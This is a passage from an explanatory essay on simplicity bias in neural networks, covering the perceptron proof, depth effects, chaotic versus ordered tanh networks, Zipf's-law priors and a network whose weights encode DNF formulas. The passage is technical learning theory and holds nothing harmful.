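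Such exceptions occur in many other systems that turn random inputs into outputs. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports many outputs far below the bound and treats them as a weakness in the bound's predictive power. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) describes such outputs as simple patterns that the particular system is not good at generating. One example is a symmetric shape that RNA molecules rarely fold into.

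The 2019 paper also explains why a random draw of weights seldom produces a simple function whose probability is far below the bound. If a simple function's probability is δ bits below the bound (smaller by a factor of 2^δ), only a few weight settings compute it. Each of those settings has an unusually short description, because it can be specified by naming the function and saying which of the few settings is meant. Only a fraction of about 2^−δ of all settings have descriptions δ bits shorter than normal, so a random draw lands ten or more bits below the bound about once in a thousand times. A list of all simple functions could still contain many that are this rare.

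Forum critics raised one objection to popular summaries of this work that concerned the direction of the claim. The experiments show that functions with large regions are simple, but readers might wrongly conclude that all simple functions have large regions. Mingard replied that the researchers do not claim this, and gave the identity function, which returns its whole input unchanged, as an example of a very simple function with a small region.

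The other objection was that "Kolmogorov complexity" is a misleading name for what the experiments measured, given the limits of LZ complexity and similar scores. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure and said the term came in through Levin's theorem. Valle Pérez and colleagues also write that there is nothing fundamental about LZ complexity. In their training experiments, networks generalised better than chance even on some targets with the highest LZ scores. These targets came from networks with random weights, so they were probably not fully random. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks' bias follows some regularities that LZ complexity misses. None of the experiments described so far identifies which measure best predicts P(f).

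The bound does not show that any bias exists, because it would also hold if all functions of seven bits had the same probability, 2^−128. Proving that a network is biased requires an argument about the network itself. The bound's rigorous form applies only to true Kolmogorov complexity and to sufficiently complex outputs, so its success with LZ scores on 128-bit tables is an empirical finding.

### A proof for the perceptron

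In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues give such a proof for a perceptron without the constant b. This perceptron outputs 1 when w1x1 + … + wnxn is positive. Let t be the number of rows on which it outputs 1. The theorem requires only that the distribution of weights stay the same when any weight changes sign, as it does for a bell curve centred on zero. Then

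P(t) = 2^−n for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1

The value t = 2^n is impossible, because the all-zeros input gives a sum of 0 and so an output of 0.

The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. Once the sizes are fixed, all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely. There are also 2^n possible values of t, so it is enough to show that no two sign patterns give the same t.

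Let A be the sum of the positive weights. For any input x, let y be x with the bits at the positive weights flipped, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of the weights where y has a 1. Then S equals A, minus the positive weights where x has a 1, plus the absolute values of the negative weights where x has a 1. So S is smaller than A exactly when the positive weights outweigh the negative ones on input x, which is when the perceptron outputs 1.

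Each x gives a different y, so t is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size is less than A, which is the rank of A among all 2^n subset totals, counting from zero. Two subsets have the same total with probability zero, so different sign patterns give different values of A and hence different ranks. Each t therefore occurs for exactly one sign pattern, which proves the theorem.

With three weights of sizes 4, 2 and 1, the subset totals are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, and t is simply A:

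| Signs of w1, w2, w3 | A | t | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| − − − | 0 | 0 | always 0 |
| − − + | 1 | 1 | x3 AND NOT x1 AND NOT x2 |
| − + − | 2 | 2 | x2 AND NOT x1 |
| − + + | 3 | 3 | (x2 OR x3) AND NOT x1 |
| + − − | 4 | 4 | copy x1 |
| + − + | 5 | 5 | x1 OR (x3 AND NOT x2) |
| + + − | 6 | 6 | x1 OR x2 |
| + + + | 7 | 7 | x1 OR x2 OR x3 |

For other sizes, some of the functions change but the eight values of t are the same.

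With seven input bits, each value of t (the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1) from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. "Always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so it has probability 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, one for each input with a single bit on. An input with more bits on can't be the only one that gives a 1, because a positive sum requires at least one of those bits to have a positive weight, and the input with only that bit on would then also give a 1. When all the weights have the same distribution, each of the seven functions has probability 1/896. For intermediate t, many more functions share the same 1/128. With five input bits, for example, the perceptron can compute 370 functions with t = 16, so on average each is 370 times less probable than "always 0".

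This implies a bias towards functions with short formulas. A function of n inputs with t ones has a DNF formula of at most t terms with n literals each, and if there are fewer 0s than 1s, a similar formula can list the 0s instead. With seven inputs, any function with at most ten 1s or at most ten 0s needs no more than 69 ANDs and ORs. The perceptron produces such a function with probability 21/128, or about 16%. For a function chosen uniformly from all 2^128, the probability is below 1 in 10^23.

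However, the theorem concerns only the number of 1s, so functions that are simple in other ways may not be more probable. For example, "copy x7" has DNF length 1. The perceptron computes it when w7 is positive, all the other weights are negative, and w7 is larger than the sum of their absolute values. For weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, this has probability 1/(2^7 × 7!), or 1 in 645,120. The function that outputs 1 only on the input 0000001 has DNF length 7, but it is 720 times as probable.

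Random networks also favour some functions over others with the same number of 1s (t), a bias the theorem does not cover. When the researchers drew weights for seven inputs from a bell curve, the seven most frequent functions with t = 64 were those that copy a single input bit. With five inputs, a copying function is about three times as probable as the average function with t = 16 if the weights are uniform, and about ten times as probable if they come from a bell curve. The distribution of t is the same for both kinds of weights, so this second bias depends on details of the weight distribution that do not affect the first. In their later review, Mingard and colleagues treat the two effects as signs of one intrinsic bias towards simplicity, but they are separate findings, and so far only the bias in the number of 1s has been proved.

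The result also depends on how the inputs represent the bits. If the two values are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, reversing every bit of an input reverses the sign of the sum, so exactly half the outputs are 1s whatever the weights are. The bias towards few 1s disappears. The researchers regard this as a peculiarity of the perceptron without b, because the bias returns when they add hidden ReLU layers or a sufficiently variable b. When the random values of b are very large, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches 1/2.

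### What more layers do

Adding layers of linear units does not change the distribution of t. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that adding layers of ReLU units lowers the average entropy of the computed function, in the limit of very wide layers and without constants like b. With enough layers, almost every draw of the weights gives "always 0" or "always 1".

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^6 random parameter settings at each of several depths, with 40 units per layer. Complex functions were more common with two hidden layers than with a perceptron, probably because the perceptron can't compute most of them. But from two hidden layers to eight, the functions computed shifted towards lower LZ complexity.

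Networks of random logic gates show how depth can have this effect. Fink, in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, solves a case exactly. The network has k inputs, and every layer below the output has k gates. Each gate computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all k values in the layer below. With two inputs and no intermediate layer, all 16 functions have probability 6.25%. Intermediate layers change this:

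| Function of two bits | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0, always 1 (each) | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| AND, OR and the six others with one or three 1s (each) | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| copy x1, XOR and the four others with two 1s (each) | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Intermediate layers make a constant output column more likely because they can lose information. With one intermediate layer, each of the four inputs produces a pair of intermediate bits. If two inputs produce the same pair, the output gate receives the same bits for both, so their outputs must agree.

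Inserting a random layer next to the inputs replaces each output in the truth table with the output of a randomly chosen row of the old table. If i of the 2^k old rows had output 1, each new row has output 1 with probability i/2^k. The number of 1s therefore drifts up or down at random as layers are added. Once it reaches 0 or 2^k it cannot change again, so the probability that the network computes a constant function approaches 1.

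Fink calculates that the constant functions begin to dominate at a depth of around 2^k for k inputs, or 128 layers for seven inputs. Before that, the other possible numbers of 1s become roughly equally likely, much as in the perceptron theorem, so an individual function with few 1s or few 0s is exponentially more probable than a balanced one. The bias again depends only on the number of 1s, so XOR and "copy x1", which both output 1 for half the inputs, have the same probability at every depth.

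Fink conjectures that repeating irreversible local rules generally produces a bias towards simplicity. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) found in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* that the outcome depends on the units. They tracked how similar a layer's activity is for two different inputs in random networks with very wide layers. With ReLU units, the similarity grows with depth until all inputs produce the same output, so only constant functions remain. Random networks made only of AND gates, or only of OR gates, also converge to a single function.

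Units that output +1 or −1 according to the sign of their sum have the opposite effect. The similarity between two inputs shrinks from layer to layer until their outputs are unrelated. If the network also receives a constant 1 as input, every Boolean function becomes equally likely in the limit of infinite depth. Random majority gates give the same result when the network also receives constants and the negation of every input. Majority is irreversible, since many inputs give the same output, so irreversible gates alone don't guarantee a simplicity bias. In Fink's networks, a layer has only k gates, and some different inputs soon produce the same layer output. A very wide layer can still produce different outputs for two inputs even when many of its individual gates give the same output for both.

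## From random weights to trained networks: predicting the completion

Deep random networks of sign units have almost no simplicity bias, while deep ReLU networks have a strong one. Earlier studies had found a simplicity bias and good generalisation in the same networks, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. Mingard and colleagues made this objection to previous work, including their own. They built their 2025 study around an architecture whose bias they could vary, so they could check whether its answers on the missing rows got worse as the bias weakened.

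### Ordered and chaotic networks

The network has seven inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output. Its hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The researchers drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its spread, σw, from 1 to 8. With small weights, most of the units' weighted sums fall in the middle of the S, where tanh is almost a straight line. With large weights, most fall far out on the flat ends, so the units behave much like sign units.

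In the ordered regime, where weights are small, the activity that two different inputs produce becomes more alike from layer to layer, as it does with ReLU units. In the chaotic regime, where weights are large, it becomes less alike, as it does with sign units. The preprint of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), proves that in infinitely wide and deep chaotic networks, the correlation between the signals from two different inputs settles at a fixed value, which approaches 0 as σw grows. In that limit, the outputs in the 128 rows are like 128 independent tosses of a fair coin, so every function has probability 2^−128 and no bias is left.

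A ten-layer network never reaches that point, but its bias towards simple functions weakens steadily as σw rises. Raising σw has little effect on a ReLU network. If a ReLU network has no constants such as b, doubling every weight only multiplies the final sum by a positive number, so each output keeps its sign and the truth table stays the same.

For each target, the researchers trained the network 1,000 times. Each run started from new random weights and a new random choice of 64 training rows, and stopped as soon as the network classified all 64 correctly. They recorded the completion and counted its errors on the other 64 rows. They compared the results with those of the unbiased learner described earlier, which stays at chance on every target.

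### What the trained networks learned

The network with σw = 1 did far better than the one with σw = 8 on targets with low LZ complexity. The gap narrowed as complexity increased, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

The researchers looked more closely at three targets, with LZ complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. The 1,000 runs produced many different functions. With σw = 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, while with σw = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. Results were similar when every run used the same 64 training rows, so the variation in learned functions doesn't come only from the choice of rows.

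Unsurprisingly, a well-functioning network often learns a function simpler than the target. For example, if the target outputs 1 on only two of the 128 rows, about a quarter of all possible training sets omit both rows, and "always 0" then fits all the training data.

This example also points to a weakness in the experiment. To obtain targets of every complexity, the researchers shuffled columns with a chosen number of 1s and sorted the results by LZ score. As Mingard and colleagues acknowledge, the simple targets this produces tend to have very few 1s or very few 0s. A column with two or three 1s in random places usually scores about 30, and "always 0" is wrong on only those two or three rows. Low error on such a target could therefore reflect only a preference for nearly constant functions. In the experiments with a complexity cap, described below, the researchers also used targets made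 by repeating a short pattern, which have low LZ scores even when they contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

### Why a strong bias can be too weak

The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. The probability P(K) that random weights give a function of complexity K depends on how many such functions there are and how probable each one is.

Suppose that each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK). Multiplying by the number of functions gives

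P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. If a = 0.9, the network produces mostly complex functions. Each function of complexity 10 is still 2^99 times as probable as each function of complexity 120, but there are 2^110 times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they are about 2,000 times as probable as the simple ones.

The measured priors look much like these two cases. From 10^8 random draws, Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for σw = 1 and rose steeply with complexity for σw = 8. They estimate that the σw = 8 network still gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That is an enormous preference, but the average is only 3 × 10^−39, so each of these functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14. Nearly all draws give complex functions. (The figure of 10^25 is rough, because the researchers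 had to extrapolate to functions that never appeared in their samples.)

Each training row reduces the imbalance by ruling out about half of the remaining complex functions. But 64 rows reduce their number by a factor of only 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19. A target needs an advantage at least that large to stand out, and the advantage shrinks quickly for targets that are simple but not among the very simplest.

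Both of these favour simple functions, so we also need to know whether the preference strengthens as fast as the number of functions grows.

### Predicting the complexity of the completion

If this account is right, the prior and the data together should predict what training finds. The prediction needs several approximations.

Start with a function f that is wrong on a fraction ε(f) of the whole truth table. Its accuracy is 1 − ε(f), so, as in *Exhaustive Learning*, it fits m randomly chosen training rows with probability of about (1 − ε(f))^m. This is the likelihood, averaged over training sets. Putting it into Bayes' rule gives

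average P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S)

This step replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which is reasonable if P(S) doesn't vary much between training sets. The power (1 − ε)^m is also approximate, because it assumes the same row can be drawn twice for the training set. For a function with four wrong rows out of 128 and m = 64, it gives 13%, but the exact probability that all four wrong rows are missing from the training set is 6%.

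There are far too many functions to do this one at a time, so the researchers grouped them by complexity:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × mean of (1 − ε)^m

They averaged over only the five functions of complexity K closest to the target, because functions with many errors almost never fit the training set. To find these functions, they listed every function that differs from the target in up to five rows, then sampled others that differ in more. They then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

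The first factor, P(K), comes from random weights and doesn't depend on the target. The second factor depends on the target but not on the network, and it peaks near the target's own complexity, more sharply as m grows. A flat P(K) leaves this peak roughly where it was, while the steep P(K) of the σw = 8 network shifts it towards complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues compared these predictions with trained networks for all three targets and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 rows. The predicted distributions followed the main trends in the measured ones. Both moved towards the target's complexity as the number of training rows increased, and both differed in the same way between the two values of σw. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one referee asked twice for a statistical test of the agreement,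 and the researchers eventually added several to the supplement.

The agreement is impressive for such a rough formula, but the formula has several limits. The researchers call the grouping step crude and justify it mainly by its success. This step multiplies the probability of all functions at a given complexity by the likelihood of the few best ones, without accounting for what share of the probability those few hold. The formula also predicts only how complex the completion will be, not which completion of that complexity the network picks or what it outputs in a particular missing row. And calculating ε(f) requires the target's full truth table, so the method can't forecast a completion from the training rows alone. Instead, it explains the outcome by separating the network's contribution from the data's.

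The prediction also assumes that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as random sampling would. The assumption held well enough in this experiment for the predictions to work. As a check, the researchers compared the results with a near-exact Bayesian calculation for a very wide network, and the two agreed closely.

### Capping the complexity

Another remedy for overfitting, from classical learning theory, is to forbid complex functions altogether. Mingard and colleagues tried this by setting a maximum LZ complexity and discarding every function above it. They used 100 training rows, which leaves 2^28 (about 270 million) completions, few enough to list them all.

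When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit all the training rows. Errors on the missing rows were lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew in a straight line as the cap rose. A standard result, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, has the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a function that fits m training rows is at most

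(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of functions allowed. If N is about 2^K, then with 100 rows each extra bit of permitted complexity raises the bound by 0.007.

Once the cap was above the target's complexity, it hardly affected the network with σw = 1, because that network almost never produced complex functions. Although the σw = 1 and σw = 8 networks have the same number of weights and can express the same functions, in 10,000 samples the first produced no completions with an LZ complexity above about 70, and the second produced none below about 70.

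The preprint also includes cases where LZ complexity and the prior give different predictions. The functions take five input bits, so there are 32 rows, and the network was trained on 16 of them. One target's output column repeats "0011", so it copies the fourth bit. Another's repeats "1001", so it outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Both have an LZ complexity of 20 and equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The σw = 1 network learned the first target but did not generalise well on the second, which had never turned up in 10^8 random draws. The poor result on the second target fits its low prior probability but not its low LZ complexity.

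Parity was even harder, and these five-bit tests produced the worse-than-chance result mentioned earlier. With seven bits, however, a network trained on 100 of the 128 rows generalised well on both parity and the repeating "1001" column. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. A network can still learn a function it is biased against if enough rows rule out the alternatives.

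### Larger problems, and the referees' objections

One referee rejected the whole approach. The referee wrote that a network of this size learning functions of seven bits was "extremely unrealistic", and that the title should have been limited to ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. The researchers defended the simplification by comparing it to the Ising model, which explains magnetism while leaving out most of the detail of real magnets. Their network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily be made to overfit, so the question of why it usually doesn't still applies in full. They also pointed to their results for very wide networks and later added an experiment with 128 input bits, but the referee was not persuaded. In that experiment, a standard network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σw didn't generalise at all.

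The objection matters for claims about the large networks that engineers use, but much less for claims about Boolean functions, which these experiments test directly.

Another referee raised a harder problem, asking what the new study added. Very wide networks are mathematically equivalent to kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, and theorists can already calculate how well those generalise. The researchers replied that such calculations show that the error is low when the target suits the kernel, but don't explain why targets and kernels so often suit each other. Explaining that requires comparing the functions a learner finds with all those it could have found, which a finite truth table makes possible. The referee recommended publication.

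For a test closer to ordinary practice, Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on two standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks had 2, 5 or 10 layers of 200 units and learned from 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs. Error rose with σw and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. A larger σw also made random networks produce more complex functions on the digits, as measured by the critical sample ratio. When the researchers made the target more complex by replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had in the Boolean experiments.

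The image results fit the same explanation but are a weaker test of it. The researchers couldn't calculate the likelihood for such large problems, so they had no predicted distribution to compare with the measured one. Raising σw can also change how easily gradient descent adjusts the early layers of a deep network, and the image experiments don't separate that effect from the change in the prior.

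### Zipf's law

In many languages, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. This pattern is Zipf's law. If we rank Boolean functions by how often random weights produce them, the networks with σw = 1 and the ReLU networks follow almost the same rule:

P(f) ≈ 1 / (128 × ln 2 × rank of f)

The formula gives the top function a probability of about 1.1%. It also gives the same total probability, about 1/128, to each range over which the rank doubles, such as 1,000 to 2,000 or one million to two million.

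The law is closely related to the flat P(K). If there are about 2^K functions of complexity up to K, and the simpler ones are more probable, then a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K. A probability of 2^−K is then about 1/rank.

In his thesis, Mingard reports the same pattern beyond Boolean functions, in work with Ridout and others. They drew random weights 10^8 times for each of several network designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, and recorded how each resulting network sorted a fixed set of 20 or 100 inputs into two classes. Apart from the few most probable functions, the probabilities fell as 1/rank in every case. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 possible functions, so the sample covers only the very top of the ranking. But the height of the curve gives a clue about the rest, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If they fell as 1/rank^1.1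 instead, the curve would be about seven times as high.

Different designs put the functions in different orders. Two networks can both follow Zipf's law and still favour different completions.

Mingard argues that an efficient learner needs a prior of this kind. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α, and make things as easy as possible for the learner by ranking functions in order of their similarity to the target. The table has N rows, and the learner sees a fraction q of them. Now count the completions that are wrong on a fraction ε of the missing rows. With H for the entropy formula, there are about

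2^(N(1−q)H(ε))

of them. Each is wrong on a fraction (1−q)ε of the whole table, so its rank is about 2^(N × H((1−q)ε)). Multiplying the number of completions by the probability of each gives a total proportional to

2^(N × [(1−q)H(ε) − α × H((1−q)ε)])

If α = 1, the bracket is never positive, and the target and its closest neighbours dominate. If α is less than 1, the bracket is positive for small ε, and slightly wrong completions are so numerous that they outweigh the target, however large the table is.

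When the learner sees half the rows of a very large table, Mingard's formula gives a minimum error on the missing rows of 29% for α = 0.5, about 5% for α = 0.8, and 0.2% for α = 0.9. So a learner whose prior is somewhat flatter than Zipf's law can still learn well, though not perfectly, at least under this best-case ranking.

A prior steeper than Zipf's law causes the opposite problem. For many targets, the learner chooses a more probable function and gets more training examples wrong than it should. This part of the argument applies to learners that expect some wrong labels in their data, since a learner that must fit every training example can't get any of them wrong.

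Zipf's law is also not sufficient. One counterexample is a prior that picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, then sets each output in the table independently to 1 with probability p. Functions with few 1s or few 0s get a high probability, and the ranked probabilities roughly follow Zipf's law. But a learner with this prior can learn only what fraction of the outputs are 1s. It gives "copy x1" the same probability as any other function with 64 ones. Mingard considers a similar prior, in which every pair of outputs has the same correlation whatever the inputs are, bad for the same reason.

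In experiments on MNIST, raising σw in ten-layer tanh networks lowered both α and accuracy. Perceptrons on Boolean inputs also had priors flatter than Zipf's law. Mingard and his co-authors found no network whose random weights gave a prior steeper than Zipf's law. Their proofs cover kernel methods and idealised Bayesian learners, so the case for Zipf's law in ordinary trained networks still rests on experiments.

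### How far the bias depends on the units

The first large experiments on random weights had already drawn the objection that they used only ReLU networks. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) asked whether other hidden units would show the same bias. They studied infinitely wide networks, where the answer can be calculated. Before rounding to 0 or 1, the output of such a network is a weighted sum of products of input variables, as in the Fourier-Walsh expansion. The coefficients are random, and their average size depends only on the number of variables in the product.

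In ReLU networks, the simplest terms have most of the weight, so a network with random weights typically computes a slightly disturbed version of a very simple function. With erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, the result depends on the network's depth and the spread of its weights. In a deep erf network with large weights, all the terms have about the same average weight, and the output resembles white noise. Yang and Salman conclude that the simplicity bias is not universal, because depth and weight spread can make it arbitrarily weak in erf networks.

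They also prove that, in these fully connected networks, products of more variables never have a larger average coefficient than products of fewer variables, when comparing odd lengths with odd and even with even. So larger weights can remove the preference for short products but can't reverse it.

The σw = 8 network mostly produces complex functions, yet each of the simplest functions is still far more probable than the average function. Whether the bias can be reversed therefore depends on whether we measure the total probability of complex functions or the probability of each individual function.

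In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the typical complexity of random networks across a wider range of designs. Their networks took points on a grid of real numbers as inputs, rather than strings of bits. They scored each network's function by how rapidly it varied across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its LZ complexity. The three scores agreed closely.

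ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size that the researchers tried. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose sharply as either increased. Other components mattered too:

| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| more units per layer | none |
| larger weights | higher, except with ReLU |
| layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity to a standard size) | removes the effect of weight size |
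| residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | much lower |
| multiplying units' outputs together | higher, even with ReLU |

Layer normalisation and residual connections are common in modern networks, usually because they make training more stable. Teney and colleagues suggest that the effect of these components on simplicity may be another reason for their success.

They also built a network whose first layer was fixed so that random weights gave every frequency equal strength. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but the trained network was practically useless because it had no bias to determine its outputs between the training points.

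For more usual designs, the complexity of the functions that networks computed with random weights correlated strongly with the complexity of the functions they learned in training. A bias towards complexity sometimes helped. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the correct output changes rapidly with the input, networks with unusual units could generalise better than standard ones.

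## A small network whose weights correspond to a logical formula

Researchers can't read a function's complexity from the weights of an ordinary network, so they pick a measure such as LZ complexity and test how well it predicts the results. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) designed a small network in which each setting of the weights corresponds to a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs). The number of non-zero weights in the first layer equals the number of literals in that formula, which is one measure of complexity, so the shortest formula for a function gives the sparsest first layer that computes it. Mingard's thesis describes the same work at greater length.

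### Building the network by hand

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and every weight from an input bit to a hidden unit is 1, 0 or −1. Each hidden unit computes an AND of literals, which Mingard calls a clause. A weight of 1 includes the bit in the clause, −1 includes its negation, and 0 includes neither.

The unit also adds a constant to its weighted sum, equal to 1 minus the number of weights that are 1. The sum then comes to 1 minus the number of literals that are false on the current input. If every literal is true, the unit outputs 1. Otherwise the sum is zero or negative, and the ReLU outputs 0. The output unit adds up the hidden outputs and returns 1 if the total is positive, which makes it an OR. (A unit with only zero weights would always output 1, so the network ignores it.)

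Take "x1 AND (x2 XOR x3)", the completion from the three-bit example that a perceptron can't compute. Its shortest DNF formula has two clauses:

(x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3) OR (x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3)

The network needs one hidden unit for each:

| Hidden unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Weight from x3 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first clause | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| second clause | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

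On input 110, the first unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 and the second unit's sum is 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1. The hidden outputs are therefore 1 and 0, and the network returns 1. On 111, both sums are 0, so the network returns 0. The formula has six literals, and the first layer has six non-zero weights.

One more adjustable setting negates the whole formula, so 2^(n−1) hidden units are enough for any function of n bits, or 64 for seven bits. If at most half the rows have output 1, each of those rows gets its own clause. Otherwise, each row with output 0 gets a clause and the network negates the result. Mingard also allows negation when measuring DNF length, so by that measure a function and its negation always have the same length.

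Many weight settings compute the same function. A three-bit network has four hidden units, and the two unused units in the example could repeat the existing clauses. The first layer would then have 12 non-zero weights, but the truth table would be the same. A function's DNF length is the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights the network needs to compute it.

### What random weights compute

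To estimate the prior, Mingard drew each first-layer weight from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and applied the negation with probability 1/2. With four input bits and eight hidden units, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. The constant functions were the most frequent, and probability fell roughly exponentially with DNF length. LZ complexity predicted the probabilities much less well than DNF length did.

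Four-bit parity never appeared. Its formula needs eight clauses, so each of the eight hidden units must hold a different one. There are 8! ways to arrange the clauses and 3^32 ways to set the 32 weights, so the probability of parity is 8!/3^32, or about 1 in 46 billion. If all functions were equally likely, the probability would be 1 in 65,536.

For larger n, Mingard derives how the probabilities scale. In a network with 2^(n−1) hidden units, and with c standing for a constant that differs from row to row:

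| Function | DNF length | Probability for large n |
|---|---|---|
| the two constant functions together | 0 | approaches 1 |
| a typical function with t 1s, for small t | at most nt | about 2^(−c × t × (4/3)^n) |
| parity of k bits | k × 2^(k−1) | about 2^(−c × k × 2^n) |

The constant functions dominate because random clauses overlap heavily. A clause is true on a given input if each of its weights is either 0 or agrees with the input bit, which happens with probability of about (2/3)^n. About (4/3)^n / 2 of the 2^(n−1) clauses are then true on any given input, which is nearly 4 clauses for seven bits and about 158 for twenty. With many input bits, practically every input makes at least one clause true, so the OR is always 1 (or always 0 after negation).

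A function with a single 1 arises when the clauses miss exactly one row and the network negates the result. The clauses miss one row with probability roughly e^(−(4/3)^n / 2), and they miss t scattered rows with roughly that probability raised to the power t.

Parities are much rarer than other functions of the same DNF length because of the spare hidden units. DNF length counts only the clauses that a function needs, but P(f) also depends on which weights the remaining units can have without making the output wrong. With four bits, "x1 XOR x2" and the AND of all four bits both have DNF length 4. For XOR, a unit is harmless only if its clause contains both x1 and x2, with exactly one of them negated, or if all its weights are 0, which allows 19 of the 81 possible weight patterns. For AND, the network can use the negated form, in which 1111 is the only input that makes every clause false,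 and 66 of the 81 patterns are harmless. The chance that all eight units are harmless is about 1 in 5 for AND and 1 in 109,000 for XOR. The actual probabilities are lower because the clauses must also cover every row they should.

For parity of k bits, any clause that leaves out one of the k bits is true on some row where it should be false. Each hidden unit can therefore use only 2^(k−1) of the 3^k patterns on those bits. For seven-bit parity and 64 hidden units, the probability that random weights compute parity is below 10^−97, far less than the average of 3 × 10^−39 over all Boolean functions of seven bits.

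The same argument applies to "copy x1", which is parity of one bit. It has DNF length 1, but every clause must contain x1, so with seven bits its probability is at most about 3 × 10^−31. A function that outputs 1 on a single input is far more probable, even though its DNF length is 7. Short formulas tend to have a high prior, but nearly constant functions have the highest, as they do for the perceptron.

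The prior also changes greatly with the number of hidden units. Mingard contrasts this with ordinary networks on Boolean data. Extra units add clauses, which produce more 1s before negation. With seven bits and 128 hidden units, at least 94% of random draws give a constant function. For four and five bits, the ranked probabilities roughly followed Zipf's law with 2^(n−1) hidden units but departed from it in wider networks. A rough calculation suggests that n × ln 2 × (3/2)^n hidden units would preserve Zipf's law. From about nine bits on, this is fewer than 2^(n−1), the number that guarantees the network can express every function.

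### Weight decay as a penalty on formula length

Ordinary gradient descent moves weights by small amounts, so it can't train weights that have only three possible values. Mingard instead used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random search that proposes changing one weight at a time. Each weight setting has a cost:

cost = κ × (fraction of training rows wrong) + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

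The algorithm accepts any change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises it by d with probability e^(−d). Mingard set κ to 1,000. With 64 training rows, the algorithm then accepts a change that adds one error about 1 time in 6 million, so once the search finds weights that fit every row, it almost always stays among weights that do. The second term is weight decay, with strength λ. Weight decay usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for weights of −1, 0 and 1 is the number of nonzero weights.

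During training, the search can also switch a hidden unit off by setting its output weight to 0, which the random draws described above didn't allow. Switching units off makes functions such as "copy x1" less improbable, because a unit that is off can hold any clause without affecting the output. If half the units are off, the chance that a random unit is harmless for "copy x1" rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

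If it runs for long enough, the algorithm visits each weight setting in proportion to e^(−cost). Among settings that fit all the training rows, only the second term of the cost varies. The posterior of a function f that fits is therefore proportional to a sum over all the weight settings that compute f:

P_λ(f|S) ∝ Σ e^(−λ × number of non-zero weights)

The sparsest settings have K non-zero weights in the first layer, where K is the DNF length of f. The second layer has far fewer weights, so Mingard ignores it. If the sparsest settings also dominate the sum, then

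P_λ(f|S) ≈ P_0(f|S) × e^(−λK) / (average of e^(−λK))

where P_0 is the posterior without weight decay and the average is over that posterior. Suppose two completions are equally probable without weight decay, and one has ten more literals than the other. With weight decay, the longer one is less probable by a factor of e^(10λ).

The assumption that the sparsest settings dominate is doubtful when λ is small. A weight that has no effect on the function can be non-zero in two ways (1 or −1) but zero in only one, so the penalty makes zero more likely than non-zero only if λ is above ln 2, or about 0.69. Mingard's experiments used λ = 0.01, which makes e^(−λK) 0.73 for a formula of 32 literals and 0.28 for one of 128. That is a weak preference when there are 2^64 completions. Yet weight decay greatly reduced the number of non-zero weights in the experiments, so the formula gives the right direction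 for the effect but doesn't account for its size.

### Training on seven bits

Mingard trained networks with 128 hidden units on 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 rows, tested them on the remaining rows, and averaged the results over ten random choices of training rows. The targets included parities of one to seven bits, functions with a fixed number of 1s at random positions, and functions whose output column repeats a short pattern.

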